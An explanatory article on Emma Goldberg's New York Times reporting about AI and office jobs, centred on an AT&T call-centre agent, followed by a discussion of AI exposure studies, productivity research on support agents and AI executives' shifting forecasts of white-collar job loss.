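# Emma Goldberg's reporting on AI and jobs, and the debate over automating office work

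## What Emma Goldberg has reported about AI and work

Emma Goldberg is an American journalist at *The New York Times*. She covered the future of work for the business desk in the years after the pandemic, and has written for the Styles section since March 2025. Her best-known article on AI and jobs is a July 2023 profile of an AT&T call-centre worker who wondered whether she was training her replacement. In an August 2024 essay, Goldberg asked whether AI might do away with jobs that the people in them find pointless. Both pieces are part of an unsettled debate about how much office work AI will take over and what will happen to the people who do it now.

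This kind of office work is called knowledge work, which is paid work done mainly by handling information, such as writing, analysis, programming or clerical work. Automation means using AI to do a task in place of a worker, and augmentation means using AI to help a worker do a task faster or better. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring because machines do the work. Automation and augmentation describe tasks, while displacement describes employment, and the two are easy to confuse. A company can automate note-taking and keep all its staff if it has other work for them, or augment its staff so well that it needs fewer of them.

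Call-centre agents fit the definition of knowledge workers because their job is handling information. An agent listens to a problem, looks up an account, works out which policy applies, explains the answer and types a record of the call. Nearly all of this passes through a computer that can keep a copy, and employers have long made use of that. In *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, a 2023 statement to the US Senate from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), Salaam describes call centres as early adopters of software that monitors workers, takes discretion away from them and automates or outsources their jobs. Call centres are therefore a reasonable early case for office work in general, although managers script and measure calls far more closely than they do most desk jobs.

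Goldberg came to AI as a workplace reporter, and it was one of many topics she covered. The Times made her its future-of-work reporter in late 2021 or early 2022 (its announcements differ slightly on the date) to cover "how employees approach work and its role in their lives", according to a notice reproduced by Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Much of the beat was return-to-office rules and hybrid work. Bracewell (2023), a law firm that introduced her on its podcast, listed among her topics managers who fear their younger staff and what to do if you think you might lose your job. In July 2024 she moved to a wider features role. The business editor, Ellen Pollock, in a memo quoted in Roush's *Goldberg takes on biz feature role for NY Times*, described the role as "ideas-driven narratives" about social and economic change. Goldberg left for Styles eight months later. Pollock's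 notice of the move, reproduced in Talking Biz News' *Goldberg departs NY Times biz desk for styles section*, mentioned "call center workers doing battle with A.I." alongside corporate diversity programmes and egg freezing. Such reporting is good at showing how people experience changes at work, but it isn't meant to measure employment.

### A call centre in Mississippi

The July 2023 story follows an AT&T agent in Mississippi, one of roughly 3 million Americans who work in customer service. According to a trade-press summary from the following week, AI tools had begun transcribing agents' calls, so agents no longer had to type up notes afterward. AI tools also suggested what agents might say next during a call.

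The transcripts are clearly automation, because software took over a task agents used to do. The suggested replies look like augmentation, because the agent still does the talking, but whether they help depends on how free the agent is to ignore them. Agents elsewhere in the union complained that they were not free enough. According to Salaam, they reported that the scripts slowed calls down and often recommended a wrong solution, sometimes one that broke company policy, so an agent could be disciplined for following it. Salaam says this is because people tend to call customer service about unusual problems, for which a script is least useful.

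The transcription service also had trouble with the Southern accents of the Mississippi staff, and its transcripts were full of mistakes. Other offices seem to have had similar problems, since Salaam also relays complaints that call-centre systems failed to recognise certain pronunciations and styles of speech. These failures show that the tools were not ready to replace agents in mid-2023, but they show much less about what later tools could do, and they are the detail in the story most likely to be out of date.

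The story also drew on a 2023 survey in which two-thirds of call-centre workers thought it somewhat or very likely that AI, chatbots and other automation would lead to layoffs within two years. This is a measure of worry, since workers can see how a tool performs on their own calls but don't usually see the staffing plan. The worry had some basis. By spring 2026, 31% of the customer-service leaders in a survey by Gartner (2026), a research firm, had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs, though far more were expanding what their agents do. It is unclear who ran the 2023 survey or whom it reached. CWA polled nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members that year with researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities, but Salaam reports no figure for expected layoffs from that poll, so it may not be the same survey.

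AT&T said it used AI to assist its employees and would always need people for "complex customer situations", but it did not say how many. If software takes the simple calls and shortens the others, a company can keep that promise with a much smaller staff. It can also use the time saved to answer more calls or give better service. A gain like the 14% that Fortune (2024) reported from a study of 5,200 support agents could lead to either outcome.

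### Ylonda Sherrod and her union

The agent in the story was Ylonda Sherrod, a sales and service representative who had worked at AT&T Mobility for 17 years and was vice president of CWA Local 3519. Sherrod took part in a White House listening session on employers' use of automated systems to monitor, evaluate and manage their workers. Speed Matters' *AT&T Mobility worker discusses impact of AI with White House staff* gives the date as May 25, 2023. Trucking, warehouse, home-care and ride-hailing workers also spoke. Officials from the Domestic Policy Council, the National Labor Relations Board and several other bodies listened.

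Sherrod had already raised the worry at the centre of the Times story with the government some weeks earlier, in much the same words. The fullest version is in CWA's *AT&T Mobility Worker Discusses Impact of AI with White House Staff* (2023). She began by conceding that AI "could be great for helping workers with simple tasks", but said the complicated ones needed human creativity. She thought it unfair that AI should replace the experience of human workers, and worse that workers were "basically training our replacements" and having to help the developers improve the systems. She ended by saying she knew AI could not replace her job, but that this would not stop companies from trying.

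That last remark makes Sherrod's position more careful than her line about replacements suggests. In her account, displacement depends on what an employer decides, and an employer may decide badly. A company could replace staff with a mediocre tool and leave customers to put up with the result. If she is right, a transcript full of errors does little to protect an agent's job.

An agent is training her replacement only if the company or its supplier uses her calls or corrections to improve the system, and the improved system does enough of the work for the company to employ fewer people. Sherrod's statement is first-hand testimony about the first condition, though it gives no technical detail about what happened to the data. She feared the second, but she still had her job.

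The Times story appeared at a convenient time for her union. On July 20, 2023, Senators Bob Casey, Brian Schatz, John Fetterman and Bernie Sanders introduced the No Robot Bosses Act, a bill to protect workers from employers who use automated systems to make decisions about hiring, firing and discipline. It would also create a division of the Labor Department to regulate such systems. CWA's *Communications Workers of America Applauds Introduction of No Robot Bosses Act* welcomed that proposal the next day. A week after the bill was introduced, CWA's *Bargaining Update* (2023) reported on it and on Sherrod's remarks to the White House, and referred readers to the Times for more of her story.

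The bill deals with software that manages workers, while Sherrod's complaint, as the newsletter quotes it, is about software that does their work. Call centres have both, and a single recorded call can supply a transcript for the file and a score for the supervisor, so a union would naturally treat them as one problem. But nothing in the bill as CWA describes it would stop AT&T from automating a task or employing fewer agents. The newsletter also cut Sherrod's opening concession about simple tasks and her closing remark that AI could not replace her job, which makes her warning blunter than the one she gave in May.

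CWA has kept up the campaign. In July 2026 Tony Barlow, an AT&T technician and another of its local officers, raised the bill at a congressional field hearing in Georgia. CWA reports that he also cited the union's three-year-old survey of call-centre members there.

Sherrod's position as a union officer affects how much weight to give Goldberg's story. In some ways it makes her an excellent source. She had used the tools every day and had known the job before they arrived. Her contract also barred AT&T from firing or disciplining her without cause, which CWA gives as the reason she felt able to speak openly. Many call-centre workers have no such protection. The issue of the union's newsletter that covered her White House visit also reported that Maximus, a federal call-centre contractor without a union, had laid off more than 700 people in May. Some of them believed they had lost their jobs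 for speaking out about conditions, and the newsletter does not blame AI for the layoffs. A reporter looking for an agent who will criticise a current employer by name in a national newspaper will therefore tend to find someone like Sherrod.

The drawback is that Sherrod was an advocate as well as a witness, and had made her case in public before the story ran. There is no reason to think she was insincere, but the union's pages and the Times story both rest on her experience, so they are not independent evidence. She was also better placed than an agent at an outsourcing firm with no contract, who may be more at risk and is less likely to be quoted. The New York Times Guild, which represents staff at the paper, also belongs to CWA through the NewsGuild, the union's news-industry arm. That is not evidence of slant in the story, but a reader weighing the choice of source might want to know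 it.

The union's survey helps show, in part, whether Sherrod was typical. Most respondents told the researchers that automated feedback tools made their work more stressful, and similar shares said the tools did not make it fairer, easier or more interesting. These results call for some caution because the sample consists of union members and the union published them to make a political case. But not all the findings were negative. Salaam also reports that tools that helped agents find product and customer information, or helped with training, improved job satisfaction. Sherrod's concession about simple tasks, which the newsletter cut, fits the survey better than the warning does.

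### Jobs that nobody would miss

Only one article on AI and work after the call-centre story can be firmly attributed to Goldberg. It dates from August 2024, just after she moved to features. The text is available in syndication in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Will AI kill meaningless jobs?*, and a short notice of the same title from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) names her as the reporter (Daniel, 2024). She writes a great deal and may well have touched on AI in other pieces. Other reporters at the Times have covered the labour-market side of the subject. Ben Casselman wrote the paper's November 2026 article on whether AI is taking jobs, which Novak (2026), in *The New York Times Doesn't Understand AI's Role in Suppressing Wages*, criticised for leaving out pay.

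The 2024 essay builds on an argument the anthropologist David Graeber made in 2013, that modern economies are full of jobs so useless that even the people doing them can't justify them. Goldberg cites a study by the Dutch economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent in which a quarter of workers in rich countries saw their jobs as potentially pointless. She asks whether those workers would be better off if AI took the jobs away. Her opening example is a software engineer, Brad Wang, who spent 15 months at Google on a project that managers kept going although they knew it would never launch.

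Goldberg sorts the jobs at risk by Graeber's categories. Executive assistants can be "flunkies", who make important people look important. Telemarketers are "goons", whom a firm hires because its competitors have them, and some programming is "box ticking". The clearest case of harm is Kelly Eden's. Eden, a magazine writer, earned extra money by drafting emails for businesspeople. One client, the owner of a chocolate company, paid her 50 cents a word until 2024, when he told her that he would use ChatGPT instead. Eden was displaced in the strict sense, losing paid work to a machine, but because she was a freelancer, her loss would not appear in any count of layoffs.

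Goldberg returns to AT&T's call centres in the passage on telemarketing. She notes that AI already scripts calls at the centres and that some representatives feel they are training their own replacements. The example is an odd one, because Graeber's test is whether the worker finds the job useless, and Sherrod had told the White House that hers took experience and creativity and that customers were worse off without them. If agents like Sherrod lose their jobs, the consolation the essay considers does not apply.

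Goldberg does not rely much on that consolation. Dull office jobs pay reliable salaries, she writes, and jobs such as paralegal or secretary have long been a way into white-collar work for people who needed training and a first chance. The MIT economist Simon Johnson told her that even someone who accepts Graeber's view should worry about eliminating these jobs, which he called "the hollowing out of the middle class". Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, is more hopeful. He expects people to move on to better work and welcomes the soul-searching. His case is mostly about psychology, though Goldberg supports it by noting that new technology has historically created jobs as well as destroying them. That history does not resolve Johnson's objection, which concerns who gets the new jobs and what they pay.

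The essay is most useful on what the remaining work might be like. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, expects companies to hire "AI babysitters", people who edit what the software produces and catch what it makes up. He thinks some workers will gain where the work divides clearly, with software handling routine cases and people handling unusual ones. Elsewhere, workers may spend their days skimming machine output for errors and be "bored silly". The sociologist Allison Pugh says that since self-checkout arrived, supermarket clerks have lost their ordinary conversations with shoppers and mostly meet those exasperated by the machines. Similarly, an AT&T agent whose software handles the easy calls could keep her job but speak only to callers whose problems the software had failed to solve.

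## What exposure studies measure, and when help becomes replacement

Goldberg's stories follow individual workers whose software had begun to do part of their work. Economists usually estimate how many other workers are in that position by measuring exposure, the share of a job's tasks that an AI system could do or speed up. An exposure score is a judgement about tasks and does not account for what employers do next, so it is a mistake to turn the results into numbers of jobs at risk, as news reports often do.

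### How researchers build an exposure score

The dominant method comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and two colleagues. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. The team took O*NET, a US government database that divides about a thousand occupations into 19,265 tasks, and asked whether a language model would let a person finish each task in at most half the time with no loss of quality. GPT-4 rated every task. Human raters covered some of the tasks, along with the broader work activities that most tasks belong to.

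A task counted as directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could save that much time. If the model would first need extra software built on top of it, such as a link to a company's records, the task went into a separate class. A directly exposed task scored 1 point, a task that needed extra software scored half a point, and all other tasks counted as unexposed and scored zero. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with core tasks counting double.

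Suppose a support agent had four equally important tasks. ChatGPT alone could halve the time it takes to write up a call. Finding the right policy and updating the account would take half as long only with software connected to the company's systems, and calming an angry caller would take as long as before. The agent's score would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 0.5. The score would be 0.25 if the two tasks that need the extra software each counted as 0, and 0.75 if each counted as 1.

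Eloundou and colleagues gave half credit to tasks that needed extra software. On that basis, they estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least 50%. These became the headline figures, but they depend heavily on the half credit. By the human ratings, the share of workers in occupations with at least 50% exposure was only 3% if existing language models had to do the job alone, and up to 49% if tasks needing extra software counted in full. Half credit also means that an occupation can count as 50% exposed when all its tasks depend on software that nobody has built.

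More recently, the MIT researchers Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task for *Who Counts as Exposed?*, published in November. They asked the same question about halving the time, but for a newer kind of tool that can plan, browse the web and work in office software through the employee's own account. Each model also received news and research passages about what AI can do, and facts about how people normally do the job. It had to split each task into parts and label it by the part that takes the most time, so that a physical examination doesn't count as exposed because it ends with a quick letter. The researchers then weighted the tasks by how much of a worker's time each takes.

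Some scores changed a lot in the version that the researchers tuned to real usage data. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals, whose jobs Goldberg described as a way into white-collar work, rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The usage data came from Anthropic, which in March 2026 published a measure that matches conversations with its model Claude to O*NET tasks. These data record what people do, but they leave out the use of rival products. Only 7.6% of the tasks showed any use, and Anthropic counts a task only if the 2023 study had rated it feasible.

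Most of the difference between the old and new ratings is in the tasks that need extra software. According to figures from Mouchel and colleagues, GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in that class in 2023, while the new raters put between 12% and 24% there. The number of workers counted as exposed therefore depends heavily on how much weight those tasks get.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings, tuned to Claude use |
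|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

*US workers in occupations that score above 0.5*

The researchers say "no data can settle" how much credit to give unbuilt software, because the choice depends on what the index is for. Someone planning next year's training courses might give it none, and someone planning for the next decade might give it a lot. A newspaper that prints only one number from this table makes the choice for its readers, probably without knowing it.

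### Why a high score does not predict job loss

Even if everyone accepted an exposure score, we could infer little about employment from it. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", so a bookkeeper gets the same score whether her employer responds to faster software by giving her more clients or dismissing her colleague.

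The best-known forecast of this type went wrong on bookkeeping. In 2017 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne placed 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation. They made a bolder claim than the later exposure studies, because they estimated the probability that computers would take over each occupation. They put that probability at 97% or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. Yet employment in the group grew by 19% over the next seven years, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body. It had doubled since 1990, while accounting and tax software became commonplace.

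The comparison is loose because the employment figure matches a series for an industry rather than an occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Accounting, Tax Preparation, Bookkeeping, and Payroll Services* (2026), which stood at 1,156,100 in May 2024. That series includes receptionists at accounting firms but not bookkeepers at hospitals, so the number of bookkeepers could have fallen while the industry grew. The industry has also stopped growing. The Bureau counted 1,128,300 employees in February 2026, about 2% fewer than in May 2024. And Frey and Osborne wrote only that substitution would come "relatively soon", which allows for some delay. Still, the industry showed no effect within seven years, although a 97% probability for each of four lines of work should have produced one.

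Radiology had a similar forecast and a clearer outcome. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the US now has more than 500 approved AI imaging products and a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, explain the result and sign the report. An ageing population also needs more scans. An exposure score could be accurate about reading scans and still not predict the shortage.

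The advocacy group TechEquity collected many of these objections in *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026), a review of 28 widely cited studies of AI and job loss. According to the review's website, *AI & Jobs*, 13 studies found that AI was causing or would cause significant displacement, 13 found the outcome unclear, and two expected new jobs to offset any losses. More than half of the first 13 had an AI model judge what AI could do, and sometimes the model was judging itself. TechEquity objects that neither AI models nor non-experts can reliably assess work they don't do, that a job is more than a list of separate tasks, and that employers don't automatically replace a worker because software can do her tasks. It also says the studies can't separate AI from other reasons for layoffs.

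The objection about who does the judging is well founded. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 81% of their answers about direct exposure, but both said yes to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who did that at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between GPT-4's answers and the humans' was just 0.22. They agreed much more when exposure through extra software was included. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers...* also describes a working paper by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico in which scores varied substantially from one AI model to another.

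TechEquity's point about employers applies more to the headlines than to the research. Eloundou and colleagues say that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation, and they admit that their analysis would largely fail if jobs don't divide into tasks. Other causes are harder to rule out. Researchers can compare occupations with high and low exposure scores, but those occupations differ in many other ways. The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives one reason for caution, since a decline that began before ChatGPT existed must have had some other cause.

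Exposure scores are still useful as a rough guide to differences between occupations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* reports average scores from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work, a gap large enough to act on without much precision. Across occupations, the 2023 scores also correlate fairly well with Claude use, at 0.64, though Anthropic's reliance on those scores makes a high correlation more likely. The scores do much worse on single tasks. Among the tasks that the 2023 study rated feasible, its labels were barely better than chance at identifying the ones people use Claude for. Equitable Growth thinks the scores can help governments decide where to direct support while better data are lacking. They also help economists choose whom to follow, as in the payroll studies of young workers in exposed jobs, but they are a poor basis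 for predicting that a particular paralegal will lose her job.

### Three meanings of "training my replacement"

When an agent says she is training her replacement, as Sherrod did, she may mean that her recorded calls improve the software, that the software teaches beginners the methods of skilled agents, or that her employer will then need fewer people. The phrase makes these sound like a single process, but a company can do the first two without dismissing anyone, or replace people with software that wasn't trained on their work.

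The best evidence on how such software spreads skill comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents. Their employer, a large seller of business software, introduced an assistant that followed the agents' text chats and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. Because training and budgets were limited, agents in the same office got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The economists could therefore compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. Managers chose who went first, so the comparison was weaker than a randomised experiment, though a small randomised pilot came before the main rollout.

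Agents using the assistant resolved 15% more customer problems per hour on average. The widely quoted 14% comes from the 2023 working paper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for less skilled and less experienced agents at 30% in the last version of their paper before publication. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled and experienced agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

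The supplier had trained the system on past conversations, labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was one of the company's top performers. So in this company, skilled agents helped train the software, which then helped train their junior colleagues. After a few months, agents worked faster during software outages than they had before the rollout, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Weaker agents' wording also moved closer to that of the best agents, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

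Other call centres may not see the same gains. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI help improved agents' interactions with customers but not the rate at which they solved customers' problems, and that it disrupted top performers' work. The chats at the business-software company were longer and more technical, so agents there may have had more to learn from the AI.

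AI can hurt experienced agents well before any jobs are cut. Danielle Li, who co-wrote the support-agent study, told the Times reporter Noam Scheiber that workers earn a premium for the rarity of their skill, and that AI "allows the skill to live outside of people", according to MIT News. If a beginner with the assistant performs like someone with half a year's experience, an employer has less reason to pay for that half-year. Something similar happened to London's taxi drivers when satellite navigation made their knowledge of the streets widely available. The National Academies report that there are as many drivers as ever, but that their earnings fell by about 10% when Uber arrived. The support-agent study had no pay data, so it is unknown whether its top performers lost out in this way.

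### When the employer needs fewer people

The study also cannot show whether the company went on to employ fewer agents. That would depend partly on the number of calls. For example, if 100 agents handled 10,000 calls a week and a tool made them 14% more productive, they could handle 11,400. If customers still made 10,000 calls, the company would need only about 88 agents (100 divided by 1.14). It would need about 94 if calls rose by 7%, and all 100 if they rose by 14%.

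Which of these outcomes occurs depends on whether the number of calls that need a person grows as fast as each agent's output. It may, if the company is gaining customers or if people who used to give up on hold now get through. But faster service alone may not bring in many more calls, because someone with a billing error needs it fixed only once. The number of calls that need an agent will fall if software starts to settle cases on its own.

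Companies have used AI both to help customer-service workers and to replace them. Wiseman (2024), in *AI may change your job but it won't eliminate many*, reported that AI tools took a group of 850 agents at Alorica, which runs call centres for other companies, from eight calls an hour to ten. At the old volume, 680 people could have done their work, yet Alorica was still hiring. That is good for Alorica's agents but weaker evidence about call-centre work as a whole, because an outsourcing firm can grow by taking contracts from rivals. IKEA gave simple enquiries to a chatbot and retrained 8,500 customer-service workers for jobs such as advising on interior design. At Dukaan, an Indian e-commerce company, the founder said he had replaced 90% of his support staff with a chatbot. Dukaan's chatbot answered customers itself, whereas the assistant in the support-agent study could only suggest replies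 to agents, so the gains in that study are a poor guide to what happens when a company buys software like Dukaan's.

Job cuts can also be hard to see from outside. Industry estimates cited in the support-agent study put turnover in contact centres at about 60% a year. At that rate, a company with 100 agents loses about five a month, and could get down to 88 in less than three months by not replacing them. It would lay off nobody, but applicants it would otherwise have hired would miss out on jobs.

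## AI executives' warnings, economists' doubts and where Goldberg's reporting stands

The best-known warning about AI and office jobs also describes companies shrinking by leaving vacancies unfilled. In a May 2025 interview, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He and others feared that employers would stop creating jobs, then stop filling vacancies, and only then replace their existing staff with AI.

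That window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, 2026), so nothing like the forecast had happened early in the window. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong because it is only about what "could" happen.

Amodei's emphasis has shifted several times since. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI automated 90% of a job, the remaining 10% would expand to fill people's time and make them perhaps ten times as productive. By June he was warning that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and he asked governments to prepare wage insurance and, if demand for labour fell permanently, a universal basic income. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to make unemployment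 noticeably higher within a year, but both men could be right because Amodei's prediction extends to 2030.

In September Anthropic set out three scenarios for the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) takes its headline figure, which has a four-year horizon, from these scenarios. One in five of all white-collar jobs is a different measure from half of the entry-level ones, and a scenario is not a forecast, so the figure doesn't show whether Anthropic has become more or less worried. The latest report of Amodei's view is *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026), from late November, in which he warns that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It is unclear whether he had said anything new, but if he had, the deadline has moved to 2031.

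Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying of computer work such as law, accounting, marketing and project management that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. In June he pointed out on a podcast that he had said "tasks", according to CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*. He now expected AI to help office workers complete their tasks rather than replace the workers, as Mousicos reports in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (2026). He was right about his wording, but predicting that AI will fully automate most tasks is a much stronger claim than predicting that it will help people complete them.

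Since then Suleyman has become more reassuring about jobs but no more cautious about the technology. In October he cited Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will reach only about 5% of human work within ten years, according to the Chinese technology news report *10年内仅5%* (IT之家, 2026). In December he said models would exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest, as Lichtenberg reports in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (2026).

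Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has retreated furthest. In 2025 he warned that many jobs would disappear completely, according to *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, although he had also written hopefully about the prosperity AI would bring. *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Claims Journal, reports that he told a banking conference in Sydney in May 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs, because AI had eliminated fewer of them than he expected. He no longer foresaw a "jobs apocalypse", though he added that the risk remained.

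Altman cited no employment figures. His main reason was that people care about dealing with other people, which he realised after he let an AI answer his messages and then went back to writing some himself. This is weak support for such a large change of mind, because people who write to a chief executive usually want a personal reply, while someone with a billing problem may only want it fixed. In October he said it was "a great time to go do the new thing", and *I think this is a great time* (Moore, 2026) presents this advice to young people starting work as a way to stand out against AI.

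### Can AI do the work, and will companies let it?

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sorts the main positions into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, the patient expect gradual change over several decades, and the excited expect AI to create more work than it eliminates. Tawil puts Amodei, Suleyman and Altman among the alarmed and Acemoglu among the patient. David Autor, whom Goldberg interviewed for her 2024 essay, is placed among the excited, though he thinks only that large-scale job creation is possible if society uses AI well. The paper came out in April 2026, a month before Altman's speech in Sydney, and he no longer fits among the alarmed.

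The case for alarm depends on four premises: AI can do the tasks, companies adopt it quickly, they cut staff instead of producing more, and the people who lose their jobs don't find comparable work. Someone who thinks each premise is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should be only 24% confident that all four are true.

There is good evidence that AI can do many of the tasks. OpenAI's GDPval test uses assignments that experienced professionals wrote and that take an average of seven hours. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a human's on 83% of a sample of 220 assignments. But Scale AI's Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take people several days, and the best system that month matched the human standard on only 4.17% of them. Newer models have since come out, so the low score is a poor guide to AI's limits.

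Unreliability may be a more lasting obstacle. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that AI models had rapidly become more capable over nearly two years, but only modestly more reliable. If 1% of a model's answers are wrong and nobody knows which, a person may have to check them all. Acemoglu, whose doubts are about the economic payoff, wrote in 2024 that "neither the economic theory nor the data support" forecasts of extraordinary productivity benefits soon. People alarmed by AI can fairly reply that he wrote this before the models they are worried about existed.

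Suleyman's use of Acemoglu's 5% figure is odd because it fits his alarm about AI's capability only if he expects very slow adoption. For AI to be able to automate most professional tasks by August 2027 and still reach only 5% of human work by 2036, companies would have to leave nearly all of that ability unused for years.

Companies have strong reasons to adopt AI quickly. It works at all hours, needs no health insurance, and might do some of the work of leading lawyers, who often bill more than $1,000 an hour. Axios said it had talked to scores of chief executives and that every one was trying to work out when AI could displace workers at scale. Workers have adopted AI quickly too. In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, a podcast transcript from Issues in Science and Technology, Autor says at least half of workers use AI in their jobs, some without their employer's knowledge.

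The warnings about jobs depend on companies reorganising around AI, though, and an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot hasn't changed how her company works. Companies' records are often scattered across old systems, licensing rules restrict who may do some of the work, and it is often unclear who is liable when software makes a costly mistake. Factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. The best reply is that new companies have nothing to reorganise. Tawil describes a working paper in which start-ups chosen at random for training in the uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. If companies like these take customers from older rivals, the rivals' slow adoption of AI will not protect their staff.

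### What happens to the workers

As with call centres, whether companies cut jobs or produce more depends on how much more their customers will buy. In Amodei's optimistic example from May, AI takes over 90% of the work. Ten people could then produce what 100 did before. All 100 would keep their jobs only if customers wanted ten times as much. If customers wanted three times as much, there would be work for 30. Autor thinks demand for health care, education and computer code "appears almost limitless". Tawil doubts that companies would sue each other twice as often if lawyers cost half as much. Demand for customer service is probably more like demand for lawsuits.

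Some companies do use the savings to grow. One study found that Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, often by making new products. Cal Newport interviewed several small-business owners for *The New Yorker* and found them using AI to build rough tools that simplified their operations without making large numbers of workers unnecessary. Neither case closely resembles a large call centre trying to cut costs.

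In a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger unions, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer accept that technology can reduce demand for particular jobs. But they argue that growth elsewhere in the economy can more than make up for the losses as long as total spending stays high enough. Their best example is the late 1990s, when the internet spread, productivity growth jumped, unemployment fell and typical workers got real pay rises. They blame decades of weak wage growth on employers' power over pay and on government policy, and call technology a convenient excuse for both.

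Those who are alarmed reply that earlier machines left plenty of work that only people could do, whereas AI may learn the new jobs almost as soon as they appear. History can't settle that point. Bivens and Zipperer allow that AI might be the exception, but they saw no evidence of it when they wrote.

Although Autor thinks the country is short of workers rather than jobs, he shares some of the alarm about what happens to displaced workers. He thinks people who lose their jobs to technology can usually find other work, but it is unlikely to pay as well because their old expertise has lost its value. If a million jobs disappear and a million appear, the new ones mostly go to other people. The United States lost more than a million manufacturing jobs to competition from China between 2000 and 2007, and many of the workers could find only jobs that needed little training, such as cleaning or security.

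The damage from AI would probably be less concentrated, because offices are everywhere. The US has lost millions of clerical jobs over several decades, and Autor notes that nobody talks about a "great clerical shock". But he expects a rapid change to leave lasting harm, because people rarely move between skilled occupations in mid-career, whereas a slow decline gives their children time to choose other work. If he is right, the patient camp's estimate of how fast companies will adopt AI matters as much to a 45-year-old paralegal as any estimate of how many jobs will eventually exist.

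Amodei, Autor and Tawil all support some form of wage insurance. Autor describes an Obama-era programme that temporarily made up half the difference when workers displaced by trade took lower-paid jobs. Someone who went from $25 an hour to $15 would receive $20 in total. He says the programme got people back to work quickly and more than paid for itself, but he wants further trials.

Ylonda Sherrod's argument doesn't fit any of the three camps. Like the patient camp might, she doubted that AI could do her job, but she expected companies to try to replace people anyway, so the reliability problems that reassure that camp would not protect her. Bivens and Zipperer are the economists closest to her, because they too worry most about employers' power. They support AI clauses in union contracts, but would probably be less enthusiastic about the parts of the No Robot Bosses Act that single out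 automated systems, since they think national policy aimed specifically at AI would do little for workers.

### What each side stands to gain

Amodei gave his warning after a day on stage promoting Claude's abilities. Software that could do the work of half a company's junior staff would be worth a great deal to employers, and critics have accused him of hype. But the softer message of 2026 was good for business too. When Altman spoke in Sydney, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that planned share sales were behind the industry's change of tone, and 华尔街见闻 also cites public hostility to AI and the lack of alarming job figures as reasons. A commercial motive could explain both the warning and the retreat from it, so it doesn't help much in deciding which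 to believe.

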